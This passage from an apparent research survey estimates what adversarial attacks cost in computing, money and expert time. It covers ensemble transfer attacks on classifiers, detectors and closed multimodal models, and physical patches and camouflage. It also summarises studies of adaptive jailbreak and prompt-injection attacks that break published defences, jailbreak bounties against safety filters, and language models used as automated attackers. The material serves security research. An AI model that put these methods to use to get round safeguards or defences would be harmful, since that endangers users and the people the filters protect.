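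They did not recover the layers before the last one, which do nearly all the computation, so the attacker could not run the stolen part as a language model or use it to compute gradients through the whole system. The $20 therefore bought precise information about a secret model, and is little guide to the price of a copy good enough to use in an attack. Training another model on the target's answers is not an easy way to get such a copy either. Oliynyk and colleagues cite an attempt to imitate ChatGPT in which the copies learned its style but were much worse at getting facts right.

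### Targets that outsiders can't query

Grosse and colleagues asked how many queries an outsider could send. The most common answer, from 36.5 per cent of respondents, was none. In another 7.4 per cent of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but not see the results, as with the roadside plate reader.

Sometimes the attacker can buy the same product and query it at home. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that label-only attacks also work on a device that protects its model from copying, and give a phone's lock and a self-driving system as examples. The attacker pays for the device once and has no account to lose. But if the device takes input only through its camera, the attacker has to show it a real object for every query. At two minutes to print and photograph each trial border, the 328 queries that RayS needed would take about 11 hours, and small printing errors could hide the tiny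 differences that the attack depends on.

If the product isn't for sale, the attacker has to build the attack on other models and rely on it transferring to the target. This sends the target no queries that could be flagged, but it succeeds less often, as with the shared patches.

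## Ensemble attacks built on several substitute models

An attacker who can't query the target can compute the attack on a substitute model, but the result tends to exploit peculiarities of that model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, using five ImageNet classifiers and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. For each photograph, they chose an unrelated false label and altered the image until one of the classifiers gave that label. The other four gave it at most 4 per cent of the time, and larger alterations did not help.

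Attacks that aimed for any wrong answer transferred far better, leaving the other classifiers right on only 5 to 39 per cent of the photographs. So one substitute was often enough to cause an error in an unfamiliar classifier, but not to control which wrong answer it gave. In an ensemble attack, the attacker computes a single input that fools several substitutes.

### The ensemble objective

For a targeted attack, Liu, Chen and colleagues write the problem like this:

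$$\underset{x^{*}}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\; -\log\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,J_i(y^{*}\mid x^{*})\right)+\lambda\, d(x,x^{*})$$

Here *x* is the original photograph, *x*\* the altered one and *y*\* the label the attacker wants. *J*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that substitute *i* gives to that label, and *α*<sub>i</sub> is the substitute's weight, with all weights adding up to 1. The last term penalizes the distance *d* between the two photographs, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In the experiments all substitutes had equal weight and *λ* was 0, which removed the penalty. The search started from the original photograph and still stayed fairly close to it.

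The researchers left out one classifier at a time, attacked the other four together for 100 steps, and tried the result on the one they had left out.

| Unseen target | Chosen label, one substitute | Chosen label, four substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The three ResNets differ mainly in depth, so when one was the target, two of its four substitutes were very similar to it. GoogLeNet had no such similar substitutes and was the hardest to push towards a chosen wrong answer. When the attacker would accept any wrong answer, attacks built on four substitutes left the unseen classifier correct on at most 6 per cent of photographs, with smaller alterations than attacks built on a single substitute had needed.

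A weakness of this objective is that it averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. If one substitute gives the chosen label a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, the average is 0.5, the same as if both gave it 0.5. The program can therefore ignore a model that is hard to fool. In the experiments, each substitute gave the chosen label for 63 to 99 per cent of the photographs. Taking each model's logarithm before averaging would give the uneven pair a loss of 2.3 and the even pair 0.7, which would push the program to fool both models.

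Newer attacks often add up a separate loss for each model. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses this form against multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which read pictures as well as text:

$$\min_{x_{adv}} \sum_{j=1}^{J} W_j\, \mathcal{L}_j\big(f_j(x_{adv}),\, f_j(x_t)\big)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \|x_{adv}-x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

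Each *f*<sub>j</sub> is an encoder, a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. The attacker alters the picture *x*<sub>s</sub> until every encoder gives it numbers similar to those of another picture, *x*<sub>t</sub>. A fixed limit *ε* on the change to each pixel replaces the penalty.

### Why shared errors transfer

Suppose an attack program tries many alterations. One in 100 exploits a weakness that all models share. Each of the others has a 10 per cent chance of fooling any given model, independent of whether it fools the rest. The program keeps only the alterations that fool all its substitute models.

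| Substitutes | Share of kept alterations that exploit the common weakness | Chance that one of them fools an unseen model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 18% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 91% | 92% |
| 4 | 99% | 99% |

Ideally, each extra substitute removes most of the alterations that had worked by luck. Real attacks do much worse, because few weaknesses are common to every model and models don't make their other errors independently. If two substitutes are near copies, an alteration that fools the first by luck will usually fool the second too, so adding the second filters out few such alterations.

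Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that, for most photographs, the gradients of the five classifiers were almost perpendicular, so the step that does most harm to one model has very little effect on another. But further from the photograph, the boundaries of the regions where each model gives the right answer lay close together. For one photograph, they mapped the regions where each model gave the attacker's chosen label. Those of the four substitutes overlapped and had nearly the same centre, and the unseen classifier had a much smaller region in the same area. This suggests that an ensemble attack works by moving the picture towards the middle of the overlap, where it is more likely to fall inside the smaller region.

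They then sent their pictures to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. Clarifai gave a label close to the one they had chosen for 18 per cent of the pictures made with four substitutes and 2 per cent of those made with a single substitute. They judged closeness by eye, but they had not queried Clarifai to develop the attack.

### When more substitutes help little

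Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, computed camouflage for the bodywork of a car, to hide it from object detectors. Before choosing substitutes, they measured how alike the candidates were by the angle between their gradients:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{|g_1|\,|g_2|}$$

Here *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> are the gradients of two detectors, and *θ* is the angle between them. A value near 1 means the detectors respond to the same changes in the same way, while a value near −1 means a change that harms one helps the other. The program starts with the least similar pair, then repeatedly adds the detector least like those it already has.

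Their comparisons support this. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, two detectors with closely related designs, made a much weaker ensemble than pairs with different designs. Performance improved as the ensemble grew from two substitutes to four, but a fifth added almost nothing because its gradients resembled those of the others. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies attacks that get AI agents to break price limits, reports similar results with GPT-4o as the unseen target. Two open models had success rates of 13 and 16 per cent separately and 41 per cent together. Adding a third model raised this only to 43 per cent, and a fourth to 45. These figures are rounded and meant as a rough description, but most of the gain came from the second model, whereas the camouflage kept improving up to the fourth.

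Substitutes that differ too much cause another problem. One detector's gradient may lighten a car door while another's darkens it, and averaging the two leaves the door unchanged. Liu, Wang and colleagues rescale conflicting gradients so that no detector dominates. They do this separately for each small square of the paintwork, since gradients may conflict on the doors but agree on the roof. The camouflage hid the car from unseen convolutional detectors 71 per cent of the time when the whole surface was treated as one piece, and 82 per cent of the time with squares of 16 by 16 pixels, though using squares made each step take about 50 per cent longer.

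Even a varied ensemble may have little in common with the target. Camouflage made against two detectors, which draw a box around each object, had a mixed effect on segmentation models, which label every pixel. The overlap between the area marked as car and the real car fell from 85 to 55 per cent for one segmentation model, but only from 84 to 80 per cent for another. Replacing one of the detectors with a segmentation model lowered these figures to 27 and 63 per cent, but made the camouflage less effective against detectors. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, an attack that succeeded 82 per cent of the time on an encoder from the CLIP family, which learns to match pictures with captions, succeeded only 39 to 52 per cent of the time on three other encoders.

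A substitute model should resemble the target, and an attacker who uses several also needs them to differ from each other. Both conditions are hard to meet when the target's design is secret.

### Other things called ensembles

Researchers who test defences also use "ensemble" to mean several attack methods used against one model. The best known is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds, so a defence can't look strong just because one method failed. The tester has the model's weights, so the attacks don't need to transfer from a substitute model.

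Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tried to get more out of such a test with the same computing. Their procedure repeatedly gives more computing to whichever attack offers the largest improvement per unit of computing, so some methods get only 100 or 200 passes through the model and others get many more. Limited to 4,000 passes, it did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences under the ℓ2 norm, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. The paper calls these passes queries, but they run on the tester's own copy of the model.

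A defender may also combine the outputs of several models, hoping that an input that fools one won't fool the rest. But whatever makes ensemble attacks transfer also weakens this defence, because if the models share an error, their combined output will have it too. In the untargeted tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, images that fooled four classifiers almost always fooled the fifth, so a vote among models like these would probably give little protection.

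### Computing and price

The computing for an ensemble attack is easy to estimate:

$$C = M\times T\times B\times 3\,C_{\text{fwd}}$$

*M* is the number of substitutes, *T* the number of steps and *B* the number of images in each step. *C*<sub>fwd</sub> is the number of operations in one forward pass, which processes one image through one model. The factor of three covers the forward pass and the gradient, which takes about as many operations as two more passes.

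As an illustration, take a patch computed against 10 detectors, with 10,000 steps, 64 images per step and 10<sup>11</sup> operations per forward pass. The total is

$$10\times 10{,}000\times 64\times 3\times 10^{11}\approx 1.9\times 10^{18}$$

operations. A GPU that sustains 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would need about 5.3 hours. At the rates of $1 and $4 an hour assumed for the jailbreak attacks, that costs between $5 and $21.

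The sustained speed is the least certain number here. The gradient search on language models ran at fewer than 3 trillion operations a second. At 3 trillion, the patch would take a week and cost between about $180 and $710. The faster figure has some support from Liu, Wang and colleagues, who measured 1.89 seconds per step with four detectors and a program that renders the car in three dimensions. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take 5.25 hours, but the illustration uses more detectors.

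An attack on a single picture is far cheaper, because it doesn't have to work in many scenes. With three encoders, 300 steps, one image per step and a generous 10<sup>12</sup> operations per pass, it would take 27 seconds and cost 3 cents at $4 an hour.

The formula leaves out several costs. The attacker has to choose the substitutes, and comparing the gradients of many candidates takes extra computing. First attempts often fail. If nine runs fail before a tenth works, the $5 to $21 becomes $53 to $213. Ten detectors and their intermediate results may also not fit in one GPU's memory. The program can then load them one after another and add up the gradients, which gives the same result but takes longer. A printed attack also needs a print shop, a camera and somewhere to test it. The poster for the plate border cost about $50, more than the whole computation in the illustration at the faster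 speed.

The largest omission is the cost of training the substitutes when no suitable model is available to download. An attacker who trained 4,096 of them, at an assumed one GPU-hour each, would pay about $4,100 to $16,400 before computing any attacks.

### Patches and camouflage for unseen detectors

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made patches against different combinations of three detectors. The table gives each detector's mean average precision with the patch in place, so a lower number means a more damaging patch. An asterisk marks a detector not used to make the patch.

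| Patch made against | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1 | 33.9* | 21.0 |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2* | 28.3 | 29.0 |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1* |
| All three | 22.9 | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| None (plain white patch) | 53.8* | 45.6* | 52.1* |

The patches clearly transferred, since each did far more harm to the detector left out than a white patch did. It is less clear how much of this came from using two detectors. An earlier patch, made by another method against YOLOv5 alone, brought SSD down to 37.5, compared with 32.1 for the new one, so a patch built on one substitute had already achieved nearly three quarters of the drop.

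The table also shows that substitutes can interfere with each other, since one small patch has to work against all of them. The patch made against YOLOv5 and SSD did less harm to YOLOv5 than the patch made without it. Adding YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN made the attack on SSD much weaker than it was with the best pair. Zhu and colleagues settled on two detectors because the third improved the average by less than one point and required much more computing.

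They adjust the weights of the detectors during the run so that the attack doesn't concentrate on whichever has the largest loss. Liu, Wang and colleagues instead give more weight to detectors that are hard to fool. Neither choice has strong support, because removing the adjustment changed the scores in Zhu and colleagues' tests by only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

Zhu and colleagues also printed patches and filmed them indoors and outdoors, with cars and people. They say the patches worked well but show only example pictures, without success rates, so the numbers above all come from digital tests.

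Liu, Wang and colleagues tested their attack physically by covering a 1:18 scale model car in printed film and photographing it from different angles and distances. Their four substitute models included convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, and transformers, which compare parts of a picture with each other. They counted an attack as a success if the detector's confidence score for the car fell below 50 per cent.

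| Detectors | Success in simulation | Success on the model car |
|---|---|---|
| The four substitutes | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Other convolutional networks | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Other transformers | 80.0% | 70.6% |

These results are much better than those of earlier printed patches on unfamiliar detectors, and the loss from simulation to reality was only 9 to 11 points. Oddly, the detectors outside the ensemble were easier to fool than those inside it. Perhaps the detectors chosen for the ensemble because they were least like the rest were also the hardest to fool.

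However, the other detectors came from the same pool of candidates whose gradients guided the choice of substitutes, so they were not completely unseen. An attacker facing a secret detector couldn't use its gradients this way. A toy car is also easier to cover precisely than a real one, which has windows, dirt and curved panels that have to be wrapped by hand. The test is good evidence that the method can still work after printing, but weaker evidence that it would work on a real car passing an unknown camera.

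### Thousands of substitutes against a malware router

Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify the type of each attached file so that it can send the file to the right malware scanner. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF, a scanner poorly suited to PDFs may let it through. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes an attack that causes such errors by changing a few bytes that do not affect how the file works. With Google's permission, the researchers got a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account after removing the file's extension. Gmail was then running the same weights that Google had published, so this was a white-box attack and did not depend on transfer.

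To test transfer, they trained their own target models and attacked them through substitutes that had the same design and similar training data but different random starting points. With one substitute and ten altered bytes, the attack succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a white-box attacker, who has the target's weights. The success rate approached the white-box rate as the number of substitutes grew.

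They then made the target harder to imitate by changing which parts of the file it read and keeping those parts secret. Attacks built on one substitute succeeded far less often, but an attacker who trained up to 4,096 models, each reading slightly different parts, could again succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. The attacker could also send test files to narrow down which parts the target read, and so needed fewer models.

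The defence that worked best scrambles the bytes with one round of the AES cipher, using a secret key, before they enter the model. The defender trains the model on scrambled files, so it can still recognise them. The attacker can train substitutes with other keys, but each key scrambles the bytes differently. Even with 512 such substitutes, attacks that changed 50 bytes succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time. Google has put this defence into Gmail.

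These tests favoured the attacker in most respects. The attacker had the target's training code and could collect some 20 million similar files, which is rarely possible for a private face recogniser or plate reader. Here, money spent on more substitutes could almost make up for not having the target's weights, until the defender added a secret whose effect the attacker could not average out by adding substitutes.

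### Closed models that read pictures

The highest success rates against commercial systems come from attacks on multimodal models. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used three open CLIP encoders to alter a picture so that a closed model would describe a different picture, the target. At each step, the program takes a random crop of the picture, enlarges it, and adjusts the pixels so that all three encoders' outputs for it move closer to their outputs for the target. The cropping produces recognisable details of the target across the picture instead of faint, evenly spread noise. After 300 steps, no pixel value has changed by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

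| Closed model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% |
| o1 | 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% |

An older attack that used a single encoder succeeded against GPT-4o at most 2 per cent of the time. But the ensemble explains only part of the gain. Removing the ensemble cut success by about 40 per cent, while removing the crops made most attacks fail.

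The closed models were unseen in the most important sense, because the researchers had no access to their weights or gradients and computed the pictures without querying them. However, the researchers used a different step size for Claude 3.5, so the targets' answers may have influenced the settings. All the tests used digital files of 224 by 224 pixels, and none used photographs of printed pictures.

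The success rates also depend on a lenient test. An attack counted as a success if the model's description of the altered picture scored above 0.3 for similarity to its description of the target picture. When Li and colleagues required every keyword for the target picture to appear, success on GPT-4o fell to 13 per cent. Under the 0.3 test, halving the permitted change to 8 lowered the success rate only to 82 per cent on GPT-4o, but to 5 per cent on Claude 3.5.

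*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) compares this attack with a newer one on later models and raises the similarity threshold to 0.8. The newer attack adds two encoders from outside the CLIP family.

| Closed model | Li and colleagues' attack, three encoders | Newer attack, five encoders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 54.3% |
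| GPT-5.4 | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 5.7% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 9.3% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 13.2% | 30.7% |

GPT-5.4 was much harder to fool than GPT-4o, but Claude 4.7 was slightly easier to fool than Claude 4.6, so newer models are not reliably safer. The two attacks also process the picture differently, so the improvement cannot be credited to the extra encoders alone. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes an attack that adjusts each encoder's weight during the run, depending on how its similarity to the target picture is changing.

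A success rate of 18 to 31 per cent on the newer models would be poor for an attacker with only one attempt, but each picture costs a few cents to compute, and an attacker with access to the closed model can check which ones work before using them.

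## Expert skill, time and software

An attack usually takes little computation, even with several substitute models, but getting it to work can take a lot of expert time. When a standard attack fails, someone has to work out whether the model is hard to fool or the defence has disabled the attack program's search without making the model any harder to fool.

### Finding out why an attack failed

Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before a picture enters the model. Pixels of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a tiny change makes no difference to the output. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a gradient attack never leaves its starting point. The defence looks perfect in this test, but the attacker can get past the rounding just by moving the pixel to 0.56, which becomes 0.6.

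An expert can detect a faulty attack program by looking for results that make no sense. If attackers may change every pixel as much as they like, they can replace the picture with a plain grey square, and no classifier should then do better than guessing. If accuracy stays high in such a test, the attack program isn't working. An expert would also be suspicious if a search without gradients, such as Square Attack, beat a gradient attack on the same model, because the gradient attack has more information.

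Once the expert knows that the rounding is the problem, the solution is short. The program computes gradients as if the rounding step weren't there, and tests each altered picture on the complete system. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with the target's particular defence in mind. Other defences need other changes. If a separate detector screens out suspicious pictures, for instance, the attack has to fool both models at once, so the program can try to increase a combined loss:

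$$L_{\text{both}} = L_{\text{classifier}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{detector}}$$

Each loss measures how close its model is to an error, and *λ* sets the weight of the detector's loss. If *λ* is too small, the detector catches the picture, and if it is too large, the classifier still gives the right answer. Finding a good value may take many runs.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it acts against its user's wishes. Most of the original papers reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

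"The Attacker Moves Second" used four kinds of attacker. The first was a gradient search, which the paper found unreliable on text. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for attacks that worked. In the third, a language model proposed variations on earlier attempts and a program kept the best. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest. The top seven shared $14,600, including $8,000 for the winner, and each challenge also paid $200 for the shortest attack that worked.

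The table compares a ready-made attack with the search attack on two models acting as office assistants. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, and PromptGuard and PIGuard are filters. MELON runs the agent a second time on a dummy task to see whether it takes the same actions.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ready-made | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, ready-made | GPT-5 Mini, search |
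|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The ready-made attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, yet the search succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios. A zero success rate for a fixed set of old attacks is therefore almost no evidence of security. When the search succeeded, it took a median of only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74 to 39 per cent.

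It is less clear how much of this success came from knowing the defence. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95 per cent of the time with full details. So a good general search was enough for most of the success here, and the details added the rest. But experts had built and run the search, and a novice would have needed that software to do the same.

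Nasr and colleagues also compared the search with the contestants on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one contestant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each combination and the search had one run. If 100 people each had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be over 99 per cent. Of the three people who tried all 29 combinations, the best succeeded on 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search. The results of an attacker working alone would probably be closer to those of these three people than to the combined results of all the contestants.

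Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took, and they assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power. They left out defences that make the agent plan all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Those defences would have stopped the attack in most of the chosen scenarios, though they suit only some tasks.

### Expert choices against random ones

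In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring what an expert adds. At FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, they collected 67 jailbreaking techniques that can be combined in over 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-built ones on requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons and about cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one of these areas.

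| Model | Universal, random choice | Universal, expert choice | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | Over $14,000 |

An expert's combination was about 12 times as likely to work as a random one on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. But if every combination costs the same to test, having an expert choose them would only cut the $58 for Grok to about $5. The $53 saved would pay for little more than an hour of the expert's time at $45 an hour. Someone who already has the toolkit hardly needs an expert when attacking a badly defended model.

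The experts mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, but more reliably. Across the ten pairs of model and area for Grok and Gemini, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. Against the two stronger models, this kind of expertise produced nothing. But Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's answers, the kind that worked so well for Nasr and colleagues. The $14,000 is FAR.AI's estimate of the least an attacker would probably spend on the random search if a universal jailbreak exists. A persistent expert might find one for less by other means.

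The prices also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the group's summary, says the prices measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices. Some successful jailbreaks used building blocks from public forums and code collections, but the researchers usually had to adapt them because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts.

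### Hours as a measure of difficulty

Testers of well-defended models often report how long they needed to break them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. In the institute's tests, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in the older model and more than 7 hours in the newer one.

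The expert needed about forty times as long on the newer model, but the two times measure different work. The newer model required developing an attack that nobody had published, while on the older one the expert only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public. If someone posted the new attack online, the next person might need only minutes.

The time needed also varies with the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, Davies (2025) said that a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Decoder reported that in 2026 the institute took 6 hours to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattack requests and did not verify OpenAI's final fix. By the time of its trends report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

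The AI company Anthropic has published much larger totals for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users ask its Claude models and what the models answer. The table combines tests from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) with the latest test, from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Total hours | Highest reward | Universal jailbreaks found |
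|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, invited testers | Over 3,000 | $15,000 | 0 |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | About 3,700 | $20,000 | 1 |
| Production version, reported January 2026 | About 1,736 | $35,000 | 0 |

In the prototype test, 183 people tried for two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. In the public demonstration, 339 participants tried to get answers to eight questions. The filters held for five days, and then four entrants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks, from a team of two, to be truly universal. It paid the four winning entries a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour of all participants' combined time. Most participants earned nothing, so this figure doesn't show what it would cost to hire people to do the same work.

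These totals can't be compared directly with the institute's 7 hours, because the institute counted only the time of specialists who succeeded, while Anthropic added up everyone's time, including that of testers who failed. In the 2026 test, one tester took 30 hours to find an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions, while all the testers together spent 1,736 hours. Someone of average skill would probably need far more than 30 hours to repeat the discovery, but the best tester might need only a small part of the total.

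Cunningham and colleagues prefer to compare systems by the number of such attacks per query. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries on the previous generation of filters and one in 198,000 on the production version. The new filters may well be better, but one attack is too few to show by how much. At the old rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 attacks on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The questions, the reward rules and the guarded model had also changed.

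A bounty may also go unclaimed because of who took part. No participant found a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the filters, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

A successful jailbreak can also make a model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one attack and to 49 per cent with the other. An attacker who gets past the filters this way may not know enough to recognise the resulting mistakes.

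### How long a real attacker would take

Seven hours of an expert's time could mean a much longer or shorter delay for a real attacker. The seven hours exclude the experts' earlier years of practice, and the UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer. Testers also have advantages that criminals lack. In the public demonstration, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, but someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged for the whole week and did not investigate people who kept setting them off, though it could in ordinary use.

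Other differences favour the attacker. A criminal may need the answer to one question, not all eight, and can switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Bounty hunters are likely to give up when the reward no longer seems worth the time, while someone with a strong personal motive may keep going.

The number of attackers also matters. Suppose 100 people work separately on the same model, and each would need 1,000 hours on average to find a jailbreak. If discoveries happen at random, the first will come after about 10 hours of work by each person. If the finder shares it, the other 99 can use it at once, and the ease of reusing an attack then matters more than the difficulty of finding it. The average time one attacker needs is therefore a poor estimate of how long the model stays secure.

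After that, security depends on the speed of repair. Let *D* be the average number of days between a repair and the next shared jailbreak, and *R* the number of days a jailbreak works before the company blocks it. The share of time during which some shared jailbreak works is

$$\frac{R}{D+R}$$

If *D*, the time needed to find a jailbreak, and the repair time are both 30 days, the model is open half the time. Cutting the repair time to 3 days reduces this to about 9 per cent. Making jailbreaks ten times as hard to find, so that *D* is 300 days, has the same effect. For some companies, faster repair may be easier.

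The repair time, *R*, includes the time the company takes to notice the attack, which may be months if people share the jailbreak only in private. Blocking the exact wording isn't enough, since FAR.AI's researchers could rebuild known techniques in new words. *R* has no limit for a model that people have already downloaded.

### Attack toolkits

Toolkits let people reuse a method instead of a finished attack. CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox are free Python libraries that contain many of the standard attacks from research papers. With a few lines of code, a user can load a model and some labelled pictures, choose an attack and a limit on how much the pictures can change, and get altered pictures back. AutoAttack requires fewer decisions because users don't have to tune settings such as the step size.

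A person who can run these programs may still misread the results. Some models take pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255. On the first scale, a common limit on the change to each pixel is 8/255, or about 0.03. If the user enters 0.03 for a model on the second scale, no pixel can change by more than 0.03 of a brightness level. The alteration then disappears when the program saves the picture as whole numbers, so the model will seem impossible to fool.

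Success rates can also mislead. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly before an attack and 10 afterwards. It is now wrong on 90 per cent of the pictures, but the attack caused only 70 of those errors, so it succeeded on 87.5 per cent of the 80 pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. The user also has to know which parts of the target system the program leaves out, such as a step that shrinks or compresses pictures before the model receives them.

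A toolkit also cannot diagnose every unfamiliar defence. In the rounding example, three of AutoAttack's four attacks would fail because they rely on gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, might still fool the model. An expert would see from this difference that the defence was hiding the gradients, but a beginner who looked only at the three failures might conclude that the defence worked.

### Language models as attack developers

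A language model might supply the missing expertise by reading a defence's code, finding the weakness and writing the attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested this on defences against adversarial examples. Their program, which let a language model work without human help, broke 75 per cent of the defences in a set of homework-style exercises but only 13 per cent of those from real research projects.

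A stronger language model did better on the real defences, breaking 21 per cent of them, but broke only 54 per cent of the exercises. The exercises were therefore a poor guide to which model would be more useful to an attacker, and to how useful it would be. Some of the difficulty with the real defences may have been in understanding the code and getting it to run, since research code is often badly documented and may depend on old software.

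These scores date from March 2025, and newer models would probably do better. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best models completed over 40 per cent of its hour-long software tasks by mid-2025, compared with under 5 per cent in late 2023. In a 2026 test reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated computer network in 2 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. However, breaking into a network is a different task from breaking an adversarial defence.

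The language model in the search attack by Nasr and colleagues found working attacks without human guidance. However, the researchers noticed no completely new strategy, so the model may have saved labour more than it added ideas. Saving labour can be enough against a model with no special defence, such as the one fooled by the AI-coded plate border.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak other language models in more than 600 pairings. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers that scored higher on the social science parts of a general knowledge test also tended to succeed more often, which suggests that these attacks depend partly on persuasion.

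This seems to conflict with the institute's finding that more capable models are hardly any safer. In data from a public contest, models' scores on hard science questions explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. But the attackers in that contest were people, whereas Panfilov and colleagues used language models. A target may be too capable for a weak automated attacker to manipulate but still be vulnerable to a skilled person, particularly if its developer has spent little on safeguards.

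Criminals can't always use the most capable models for attacks. The best closed models may refuse to help, while open models, whose refusals are easy to remove, were four to eight months behind them, according to data the institute cites. Someone who uses an open model to attack a leading closed one will therefore often have the weaker model. A person with some skill could make up part of the difference by correcting the attacking model's failed attempts, but someone who relies on the model for all the expertise could not.

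## What one person can do with rented computing and AI assistants

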